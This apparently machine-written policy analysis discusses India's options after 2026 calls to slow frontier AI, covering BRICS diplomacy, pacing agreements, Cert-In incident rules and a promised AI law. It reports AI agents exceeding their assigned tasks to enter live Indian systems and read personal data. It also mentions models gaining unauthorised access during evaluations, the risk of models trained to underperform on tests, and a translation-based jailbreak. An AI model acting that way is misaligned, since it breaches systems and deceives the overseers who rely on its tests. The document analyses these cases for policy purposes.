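Ashoka had the same difficulty with his judges, so he sent inspectors to check on them. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies follows the same reasoning, but Ashoka's inspectors worked for him and could do little about his own faults. Evaluators who answered only to the company could likewise do little about faults in its leadership.

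The objection about policy is stronger, but it sets too high a standard for a principle. Gandhi's test settles whose interests a decision-maker should consider first, which is enough to rule out some common arguments. "Whoever wins AI wins" fails because it leaves out what a poor farmer would gain. The IT ministry's September reply is incomplete by the same test, since a woman in Jharkhand can lose her payments because of a model that no Indian built.

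The principle also favours some measures however large the risk of catastrophe is, so they don't have to wait for agreement on it. Banks and welfare offices could keep a way of paying people when their computers fail, and the government could help clinics use existing AI models. Both would help the farmer with or without a slowdown.

Gandhi's talisman tells the decision-maker to recall a person's face, which is easier than asking that person what they want. Ashoka called all men his children and decided what was good for them. An official in New Delhi could use the talisman the same way, by imagining a grateful farmer who wants what the ministry has already planned. The question about control is harder to answer this way, because the ministry would have to find out what the farmer wants AI to do for her and which decisions she would rather make herself.

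## Proposals that India broker an agreement to slow frontier AI

In 2026 India chaired BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It hosted the group's 18th summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, the same weekend that Amodei called for a slowdown. China's leader, Xi Jinping, and the heads of several other large countries attended. The day after the summit, Mithun MK (2026) argued in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in The Pioneer, that India had missed an opportunity and should now open talks on a pacing agreement itself.

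### What the BRICS leaders agreed

The BRICS leaders adopted their declaration on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared. They recognised that AI "presents immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all", according to a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). They also called for safety, security and wider access, particularly for the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), and promised training in digital skills. MK noted that they acknowledged AI's risks but did not propose restraining frontier development.

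Two more general passages matter to a country that wants a say in AI rules. El Ciudadano's English text, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), commits the leaders to "greater and more meaningful participation and representation" of developing countries in global decisions. In Xinhua's Chinese text, the leaders also condemn unilateral coercive measures that break international law, such as sanctions, partly because these deepen the digital divide. It is doubtful that the June order against Anthropic's models was such a measure, but India could cite the passage if a longer cut-off followed.

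BRICS's position on AI has changed little. In a 2025 statement on AI governance, BRICS leaders asked for rules that reduce risks, meet the needs of all countries and respect national sovereignty. On 27 October 2026, six weeks after the calls for a slowdown, representatives of the members' parliaments met and again supported fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

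Xi made a more specific offer. On the first day, he proposed a BRICS initiative on AI and "New Industrialisation", according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists the five proposals Xi presented on the second day. The first was a BRICS open-source AI community, in which members would collaborate on large language models and China would support specialised training. The others covered investment, a shared cloud platform for digital skills, smart factories and training engineers. None of the five concerned the pace of frontier development.

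The offer was appealing three months after Washington switched off Fable 5. Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026), a Hindi news report, presented it as Xi's answer to Trump's restrictions and noted that India had yet to respond. India had reasons to hesitate. At its own AI summit in February, it had proposed a path between Washington and Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). Beijing was also considering curbs on Chinese models, according to Stan's *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (2026). If those curbs covered the strongest models, BRICS members would share only weaker ones.

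### The case for an Indian initiative

MK's criticism of the summit is a little unfair. Governments prepare such declarations over months, and India had held more than 400 BRICS meetings in 30 cities before and around this one. Nobody could have added a reply to an essay that came out the same day. But India could have raised the Hugging Face attack, which was two months old by then, or the employees' letter in July, which had already asked for an international effort.

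MK also wrote that a call for a pause now had support inside the American AI industry. The executives had supported only a slowdown, and an Indian negotiator who opened by demanding a pause would probably lose their support. But the column's proposal itself was much closer to a pacing agreement, with a halt only under certain conditions.

MK wanted India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier AI states, arguing that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before AI disrupts them. The following day, Nitin Desai, the former UN official, also called for a negotiated consensus, but MK's column gave more detail on what the agreement should contain.

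**Embedded evaluators.** As in the first step of Amodei's plan, frontier companies would give independent evaluators access to their training systems and records. A figure in the column helps explain why evaluators need so much access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, or about one in every 47,000 runs. At that rate, an outside tester doing 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one case, and would need roughly 141,000 runs for a 95% chance. The real rate must vary a lot with the type of test, but a foreign institute that borrows a model for two weeks could easily miss a failure that someone with access to the developer's records would find.

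**Capability thresholds.** Governments would agree on abilities that trigger extra testing or a temporary halt. They would not have to agree on what counts as artificial general intelligence, a term with no settled definition. In a hypothetical example, a model that broke into a well-defended company network in one of ten attempts might need further tests, and one that succeeded in five of ten might be halted until its developer had better safeguards.

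MK gave no numbers for the threshold, and the negotiation would largely be about them. If today's models already exceeded the threshold, the halt would start at once and Washington would refuse to sign. A threshold high enough for everyone to accept might not be reached until after a serious attack. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the agreed tests, which is another reason to have evaluators who can watch the training.

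A third-party evaluator can report on a company that gives it access, but the United States and China would each also need to know that the other had no undeclared project. Neither would readily show foreigners systems that its armed forces might use. Inspection would also be hard to reconcile with the emphasis on sovereignty in the 2025 BRICS statement, which India and China both supported. An agreement might have to begin with less intrusive checks, for example on how much electricity and computing power the largest data centres use. Countries would accept such checks more readily, but a developer could evade them more easily by hiding a modest training run among ordinary work.

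A fixed review date is the simplest part of the proposal, and a valuable one for a country that is behind. Without a date, the leading companies could grow comfortable with a temporary limit and keep it. But a review would not end the limits by itself, so India would be better protected if they lapsed unless the parties renewed them. The drawback is that one government could then end the agreement by refusing to discuss it, even if the danger had grown.

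MK wanted India to combine restraint with wider access to AI, computing power for public purposes and systems in local languages. India is already building the local-language systems, so it would need the other parties mainly for computing power and access to foreign models. A pacing agreement would be a natural place to put the spoken American assurance in writing.

### Would a pause preserve the existing order?

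MK asked for access because a pause without it "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". This fear has a long history in India, which has always refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 on the ground that it discriminates. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. It offered the other countries benefits in return, including help with peaceful nuclear technology, but India did not think these made the division fair.

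A limit on frontier AI alone would leave latecomers free to advance, whereas the treaty barred them from acquiring the weapons. This difference favours a slowdown. Whether latecomers would catch up depends on how much they rely on the leaders.

The starting figures in this example are invented. Suppose that India is 15 months of progress behind the frontier, where one month of progress is the amount the frontier normally advances in a month. If the frontier runs at half speed for a year, it gains 6 months of progress instead of 12. The gap at the end of the year is 15 months plus the frontier's progress that year, minus India's.

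| | Frontier's progress | India's progress | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Slowdown, and India keeps its pace | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Slowdown, and India's pace falls by a quarter | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Slowdown, and India's pace halves | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Slowdown, and India's pace falls by three-quarters | 6 | 3 | 18 |

So a slowdown would preserve the hierarchy only if it slowed India as much as the leaders. That could happen, because Indian developers learn from frontier models by reading about new methods, training small models on the answers of large ones and using AI tools to write code. But a developer 15 months behind could still learn a great deal from existing models during a one-year slowdown. India's pace would probably fall by less than half in that first year, which would leave the gap at 9 to 15 months. The longer the slowdown lasted, the fewer existing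 advances India would have left to learn from.

In the last row the gap widens to 18 months, which slower frontier development alone seems unlikely to cause. The gap might grow that much if the agreement also stopped companies from publishing open-weight models or made chips harder to buy. MK was right to tie restraint to access, because the terms of access would affect India's position more than the slowdown itself.

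A slowdown would do little to help India catch up. If frontier developers worked at half speed for a year while India kept its usual pace, the gap would narrow by at most six months, however far behind India started. Judged by training compute, India's best model is several years behind the largest known runs, so six months would not bring it close to the frontier. If India's pace also halved, its position relative to the leaders would not change, but its models would be six months of progress worse than without a slowdown. Users such as Indian clinics would notice that loss in quality more than India's ranking.

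The same arithmetic partly explains the US government's resistance. A Chinese developer that was six months behind and stayed outside the agreement would catch up with American developers by the end of the year. Any Indian proposal would have to bind China too, as MK's did.

### What India has told the United Nations

India's official diplomacy has focused more on who benefits from AI than on how fast companies develop it. Its fullest recent statement came on 7 July, before the employees' letter, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, asked for AI that preserves human oversight, upholds human rights and resists misuse. He also wanted AI to bring growth to everyone without rules that stifle innovation.

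Singh came closest to the later debate when he warned that divisions between countries should not let technology "outrun diplomacy". He asked for faster diplomacy but did not ask for the technology to be slowed. He urged the delegates to choose consensus "before the choice is no longer theirs to make", a stronger warning than any the IT ministry's officials gave in September.

Singh insisted that the talks be held at the United Nations, where every country has a seat, while MK wanted India to approach the United States, China and other frontier states directly. A small group could agree faster, and no other countries have frontier models to limit. But it would exclude other developing countries, and MK wanted an Indian initiative in order to give them a say. India could reconcile the two proposals by negotiating the limits in a small group and taking the provisions on access and incident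 reporting to the UN.

The disagreement over timing is harder to resolve. Singh told the Geneva meeting that developing countries must close their gaps in capacity before they can take a meaningful part in AI governance. Building that capacity will take years, and the executives were worried about the next 6 to 12 months. If India waits until every country can test a frontier model, it will have no part in the first agreement. It could instead propose that the agreement fund testers from developing countries to join the evaluators and learn on the job.

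The calls for a slowdown did not change India's emphasis. In September, foreign minister S. Jaishankar chaired a meeting of Global South ministers in New York, on the margins of the UN General Assembly. He told them that AI must not create new divides and called for more cooperation among their countries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). His remarks, like the IT ministry's reply that week, left open whether American and Chinese companies should slow down.

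MK's proposal would fit Jaishankar's theme better than it might seem. If only a few American organisations can use the strongest models, as happened with Mythos 5 in late June, faster frontier development can itself create a divide. India could support a slowdown for that reason without accepting any particular estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It is unclear whether India was one of the other four countries.

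Signing the Paris Call would not have meant that India supported a slowdown, because the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. MK's thresholds and review date were meant to supply both. The alerts are the useful part for India, which uses a great deal of foreign AI and would otherwise often learn of failures from the news. But the alerts would provide little information about companies that stayed outside, including Google.

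On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). India would find this hard to oppose, because Guterres was asking the UN to do what Singh had called its proper work in his Geneva speech. Independent oversight could also include the kind of inspection that MK wanted.

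A year is very short for the UN. Its members agreed on the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the Geneva dialogue that arose from it first met 22 months later. A framework that must satisfy every country may also repeat the general wording of earlier declarations. India could help by offering a short draft on one subject, because officials can negotiate a text faster than a principle.

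### How much influence India has

India's large market gives it influence mainly over companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to listen if India, their second-largest market, asked them to share incident reports with its regulators. But the heads of both companies already favour a slowdown, and the main obstacle is the US government, which does not depend on Indian customers. India also could not easily threaten to shut out American models, because its own software firms now build products on them.

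India has a better record as a host. Delegations from more than 100 countries came to its AI summit in February, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all attended, according to BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative*. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations supported the final declaration. The United States and China were among them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments.

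The text drew many supporters largely because it required little of them. A pacing agreement needs far fewer signatures, but each government that matters would have to give something up. India has shown that it can bring the right people to New Delhi, which is useful when they would otherwise not meet, but it has not yet shown that it can get them to accept a limit. MK made a similar criticism, writing that the Modi government had built forums and declarations but had not publicly argued that some technical progress might need to slow.

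India also has ties to both the United States and China, as a member of the American-led Pax Silica and of BRICS. These ties are less useful because Washington and Beijing are already setting up their own hotline for AI incidents. As a broker, India would have to offer something the two cannot arrange between themselves, such as the support of other countries or inspectors whom neither side appoints.

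Trust is also a problem with Beijing. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng and Du, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that Chinese analysts saw shared interests with India in AI applications and open-source technology but thought cooperation would need greater political trust. If the two governments find it difficult to share software, China is unlikely to let India help inspect its laboratories.

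India has no frontier laboratory, so it cannot offer to hold back a model in exchange for restraint by others. This matters less for a mediator than for a party to the agreement. Norway hosted the secret talks that led to the Oslo Accords of 1993, although it had no part in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. But someone in talks on AI would have to judge whether a test result is credible, and India has much less experience of testing frontier models than Britain does. India could bring in outside specialists or ask Britain to co-host.

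American opposition is the most serious obstacle to these proposals. If India campaigned publicly for a halt, the United States could delay sales of the chips India needs without having to give a reason. India would be taking that risk for a proposal that the United States would probably reject.

That is a reason to start with something the Trump administration has already accepted in another form. India could propose that the American-Chinese hotline also send warnings to other countries whose computers an incident might reach. During the RubyGems attack, a warning within hours would have told Indian companies which packages to avoid. The proposal would not require anyone to slow down or reveal how they train their models. It would achieve much less than the agreement MK proposed, but governments that regularly exchanged such warnings would have better evidence for deciding whether they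 needed limits and where to set them. India chairs BRICS until the end of the year, so it could still put the idea to the other members in that role before China takes over in 2027.

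## From no AI law to a promised one

The IT ministry refused in September to pause AI research, but it did not rule out regulating AI. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a general AI law. By late October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying that it needed one. The calls for a slowdown came between those statements but did not start the change. Vaishnaw and S. Krishnan, his ministry's senior civil servant, had already begun to talk about a law in June and July.

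### The case against a general law

The ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They consist of seven principles and recommendations in six areas, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), and companies do not have to follow them. Under one principle, "Innovation over Restraint", India should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. The officials who saw no reason to pause in September 2026 were therefore applying a policy the ministry had published ten months earlier.

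The guidelines also recommended searching for gaps in existing law, for example over who is liable when an AI system causes harm. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) listed three bodies the guidelines proposed: an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute.

On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that it could rely on existing laws and industry regulators, and that a single AI law for all sectors was unnecessary at that stage. This view is defensible. India's central bank, for example, understands lending better than a new AI regulator would, and it already has powers over a bank whose software treats customers unfairly.

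But this approach leaves out the companies that train general-purpose models. The central bank can question an Indian bank about the model it uses, but no industry regulator in India supervises the American company that built it. The harms the government named in December included bias, discrimination and exclusion, which arise when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about people, not when an agent breaks into computers during a developer's tests.

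The government did make binding rules where it saw an urgent need. In February 2026 it amended its rules for online platforms to deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Platforms such as X and Instagram must now remove AI-generated content within three hours after a court or competent authority flags it. The ministry had published its draft in October 2025, less than four months before the amendment.

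In June Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India (PTI) that the country's information technology law long predated the rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework. On 3 July Krishnan said that existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported that he would not say when a law might appear.

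Later that month Krishnan gave an international reason. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports an interview in which he said that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now "regulating access to certain frontier models". Washington had restored access to Fable 5 less than three weeks before. Krishnan took the American controls as a sign that opinion had shifted towards regulation, and he wanted India's rules to be "well-calibrated" so they would not stifle innovation.

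### Who has to report an incident

India already had a strict rule on reporting cyber incidents. In April 2022 Cert-In, the IT ministry's computer emergency response team, ordered companies, data centres, online platforms and government bodies to report listed incidents to it within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The list includes attacks on AI systems. Disobeying Cert-In can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison. European companies, by comparison, have 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

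The officials who rejected a pause in September probably had this order in mind when they told PTI, in a story Business Standard published, that a duty to report AI safety incidents already existed. They promised to tighten the requirements for the timing and content of reports. But the deadline was already six hours, which left little room to shorten it, and the rule turned out to have a different weakness.

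Late on 15 October, Cert-In issued a "critical" advisory after AI companies told it that agents they were testing had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of several Indian organisations. The agents had read business records, including personal data, after finding login details that the organisations had left exposed. Government sources told PTI that no significant organisation was involved and there were no major financial losses, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In alert on AI agents an early warning, no major financial loss* (2026).

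PTI reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions, while Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reported that most had not. Either way, the six-hour rule did very little good, because organisations can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The developers learned of the intrusions when they reviewed their own records. But it is far from clear that the 2022 order obliges a foreign company to report what its agents did during a test, and PTI described the disclosures as voluntary.

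The advisory damaged the ministry's September argument more than any columnist had. India did not build frontier models, but agents built on them had entered Indian computers during research that no Indian organisation had chosen to take part in.

On 4 November Cert-In published guidelines on AI security audits. They call for all government and private bodies to report AI security incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The 2022 order had already set both figures, but the guidelines made it clearer that the reporting duty covers AI incidents of every kind.

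The guidelines do more for the content of reports. Companies must be able to trace their training data, prompts and system changes, and must synchronise the clocks in all parts of an AI system, so that an investigator can work out what happened and in what order. They must also assign each AI system a risk tier (low, moderate, high or critical) based on how severe an incident would be, how freely the system acts, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone could reverse the damage. A chatbot that tells farmers the price of onions would presumably fall in a low tier, while an agent that can move money between bank accounts without approval would fall in a high one, since the bank may never recover a payment. Higher tiers come with deeper, more frequent and more independent audits.

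The guidelines give startups no exemption for high-risk and critical systems. But they do not state the legal provision behind them, the date they take effect or the consequences of ignoring them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The 2022 order already makes incident reporting compulsory. Until Cert-In explains its legal basis, a company could reasonably treat the rest of the guidelines as strong advice.

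Even full compliance would only partly solve the problem that the October intrusions exposed. Six months of good logs would help an organisation find out later what an agent had read, but would not alert anybody at the time. Rajesh Chhabra of the cybersecurity company Acronis told Business Standard that an intruder with a valid password does not set off an alarm. Ganesh Iyer of Trellix, another security company, advised businesses to ask for concrete evidence that their AI defences can spot the misuse of a valid login. Both men work for companies that sell security products, but the advice is sound and applies equally to human thieves.

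### The White House accord

Eight days after the Indian officials spoke, President Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord. The companies promised to monitor their models through internal controls, set up oversight teams, accept independent audits and give their boards a role in oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, as PTI reported in Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026).

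Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said each company would first review its own risks. Outside auditors and evaluators would then examine its work, and the board would independently review the auditors' reports. He called the accord "a start", according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). Amodei, who also attended, said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

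The accord has no legal force. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's own directors decide what to do about it, and they answer to shareholders and may lose money by delaying a model. Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other". They have some reason to, since a disaster at one would bring stricter rules for all. But a company that suspects it shares a rival's fault has a reason to keep quiet.

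The accord's signatories did not announce a waiting period or any other limit on the pace of development. For India, outside audits might make another intrusion less likely, but the companies did not promise to show the results to foreign governments or to warn them of incidents.

### How Indian industry responded

PTI published the reactions of Indian industry figures on 4 October. They wanted India to write its own safety framework rather than copy the accord, but disagreed about how much of the framework should be compulsory.

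Srikanth Velamakanni, the chairman of Nasscom and head of the AI company Fractal, called voluntary measures "necessary but woefully insufficient". He wanted binding rules, including on transparency, and pointed to medicines and aviation, where strong and technically competent regulators had improved safety and public trust without stopping innovation. Trade associations usually prefer voluntary rules, so his view carries some weight. But most of Nasscom's members use frontier models rather than build them, so strict rules for developers would place little direct burden on them.

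His comparison implies, though he did not say so, that an AI regulator with powers like those of drug and aviation regulators would considerably slow the release of new models. A drug regulator makes a company wait for trial results, often for years, and an aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft. Admiration for these regulators is hard to reconcile with the view that safety rules need not delay anything.

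Velamakanni also wanted to prevent the worst outcomes while keeping frontier models available to Indians and others in the Global South. These aims can conflict. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. Companies might do the same in India if its rules were vague or expensive to follow. The size of India's market gives it some protection, and companies would have little reason to leave over a modest rule, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

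Ganesh Gopalan, a co-founder of Gnani.ai, was more concerned with competition. His company builds voice systems for Indian languages with support from the IndiaAI Mission. He wanted the same rules to apply to foreign and Indian frontier models because they compete for the same customers. Otherwise, an Indian law might in practice bind only the companies that Indian officials can easily reach, which are also the least likely to have dangerous models.

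Identical rules can still burden a small company more than a large one. If a compulsory audit cost 20 million rupees, OpenAI would barely notice, while a startup in Bengaluru might have to give up several engineers to pay for it. A rule that applied only above a certain level of capability would treat all companies alike in law but would in practice affect mainly the large foreign developers. Such a rule is compatible with Gopalan's principle as long as the threshold depends on what a model can do and not on who made it.

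Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, wanted an industry commitment to cover testing before deployment, independent audits, reporting of serious problems and named people responsible for AI risks. Amit Khanna of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton Bharat asked for systems that work reliably in Indian languages and do not exploit people who know little about AI. Companies could promise all of this voluntarily, or Parliament could require it.

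Other experts thought self-regulation could be enough, and many favoured a mixture of the two, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026). The case for voluntary measures is stronger than Velamakanni's phrase implies. The American companies reached their accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, faster than a parliament is likely to pass a law. Tests for dangerous abilities are also changing fast, so a law that specified today's tests might soon require useless ones.

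The events of the next two weeks gave each side an argument. Cert-In learned of the October intrusions only because AI companies volunteered the information, and the threat of heavy penalties might make companies less willing to search their records for such failures. But India was relying on the goodwill of companies that had reason to hide them. Authorities in several countries protect pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, while keeping the power to punish recklessness and concealment. An Indian law could address both concerns by treating AI developers the same way.

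### The call for a safety institute

On 20 September, the day before the ministry's refusal, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access, and blamed the agents' rogue behaviour on unchecked training runs. B. Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had chaired the committee that drafted the 2025 guidelines, so the call did not come from an opponent of the government's approach. Three days later, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a renewed debate over independent testing and binding oversight.

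India does have an AI safety body, the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Vaishnaw announced it in January 2025 as a hub that would work through universities and other partners, rather than as a single large laboratory. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" component, which supports projects on deepfake detection, privacy, bias and AI risk assessment.

Yet on 1 October 2026 the Hindustan Times still published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. The article defined such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. Britain's institute has a permanent staff for this work. A network of research grants can produce a good deepfake detector without anyone in it being responsible for examining the next Claude or GPT model. The dispute over whether India already has an institute is about the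 lack of anyone with that responsibility.

The article warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world and India would "inherit their answers". Language is the clearest example. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer harmful requests that it refused in English by translating them into languages such as Zulu. Developers have had three years to fix this, and an Indian institute could test whether they have done so in Santali or Maithili. American tests for prejudice may also focus on race and miss caste.

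A new institute would probably miss rare failures, such as agents breaking out of their test environments, and could not count on seeing models before release. But it could start by testing models once they are on sale in India, which needs nobody's permission. It could buy access like any other customer, test each model in Indian languages and against copies of Indian payment software, and publish the results within days. Banks and hospitals would then know more about a model before they relied on it, though the tests would not prevent a dangerous release.

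### A paper promised within a month

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw said he would ask his ministry for a consultation paper on regulation within a month. The paper would form the basis of the rules, according to Aryan (2026) in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*. He called safety in the use of AI the most important point. According to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), he gave particular attention to deepfakes, "a nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", and also listed harm to users, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and training for workers.

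He wanted to combine legal duties with technical tools, an approach he called "techno-legal". An example is a requirement to label fake videos, together with software that detects them. He also said that "the bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry", according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. That would have pleased supporters of voluntary measures, although a law can also make companies responsible and punish them for neglecting their duties.

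In the same speech Vaishnaw said the government expected to need 10,000 GPUs under a five-year supply agreement and would begin with a tender for 5,000. If all 10,000 are added to the IndiaAI Mission's shared pool of roughly 38,000, it will grow by about a quarter. The minister evidently saw no conflict between stricter rules and more computing power, and there is little conflict when the rules are about deepfakes and chatbots.

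Vaishnaw used stronger language on 23 October, at the broadcaster NDTV's World Summit in New Delhi. He said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He now expected the consultation paper in the "coming weeks" but gave no date. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had changed his mind since the previous December. Cert-In's advisory, issued eight days earlier, may have strengthened his view, but Krishnan's remarks in July show that the ministry was already moving towards a law.

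At the same event he urged the countries with the world's three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. This was more relevant to the slowdown debate than anything the ministry's officials had said in September. Governments cannot agree to halt development at a given level of ability until they agree on how to measure that ability, although shared evaluations would not slow development by themselves.

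The month ended on 8 November without a consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. Anthropic had published new encryption results found by AI the week before.

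The ministry's reason is plausible, because a paper written in October mainly about deepfakes could well have looked out of date by December. But it is hard to reconcile with the refusal in September. If frontier development were not India's concern, progress at the frontier would not delay its rules on AI use. The delay also supports one argument for a slowdown, that governments need time to understand each generation of models before the next one arrives.

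Ongoing developments are a poor reason to delay the consultation paper for long. New frontier models now appear every few weeks, so a ministry that waits for developments to settle may never publish. The paper could have included an open question about encryption, since the purpose of a consultation is to ask questions.

India's last big technology law shows how long the remaining steps can take. A government committee published a consultation paper on data protection in November 2017, Parliament passed the law in August 2023, and the ministry issued detailed rules in November 2025. Most of the duties do not apply until May 2027, nine and a half years after the paper. An AI law that took a third of that time would take effect in 2030, too late for the dangers that worried Amodei. The government would do better to use its existing powers for urgent dangers. It changed the deepfake rules in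 under four months, and Cert-In can issue an order without waiting for Parliament.

### Whether the rules would reach frontier models

Most of the risks on Vaishnaw's list do not require a frontier model. A scammer can clone a voice with free software, and a lonely teenager can become dependent on a fairly simple chatbot. These harms affect many Indians now and deserve attention. But India already has binding rules on deepfakes and is least prepared for the risks from frontier models, which a law confined to these harms would do the least to address.

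The best evidence that the law might go further came from government sources who spoke to PTI after the October advisory. They said AI agents would be one of the priority areas and that the consultation paper could examine whether agents need limits. The sources were anonymous and did not commit the paper to examining limits. But any resulting rule would directly affect frontier models, because the most capable agents run on them.

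| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on a foreign frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cert-In's 2022 order | Organisations that learn of an incident | Unclear for the developer's own tests |
| Deepfake rules of February 2026 | Online platforms | Applies if it also runs a platform |
| White House accord | The American signatories | Voluntary audits, no promise to inform India |
| Cert-In's audit guidelines of November 2026 | Organisations that use AI | Indirect, through its Indian customers |
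| The promised AI law | Undecided | Possibly limits on agents |

A limit on agents in use would still not cover what happened in October, when developers were testing their own agents and no Indian customer had switched them on. To cover such a case, the law would have to apply to a developer's conduct abroad when it affects a computer in India. There is a precedent for this, as the Information Technology Act already covers offences committed outside the country that involve an Indian computer. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices and many customers in India, so they would have good reason to obey.

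Such a law could require any company that sells AI in India to tell Cert-In within six hours of learning that one of its models has entered an Indian system without permission, during a test or otherwise. Cert-In might be able to impose this requirement by amending its 2022 order, without waiting for the consultation paper. The law could not slow training in America, and it would do little about criminals who run a downloaded model on their own machines.
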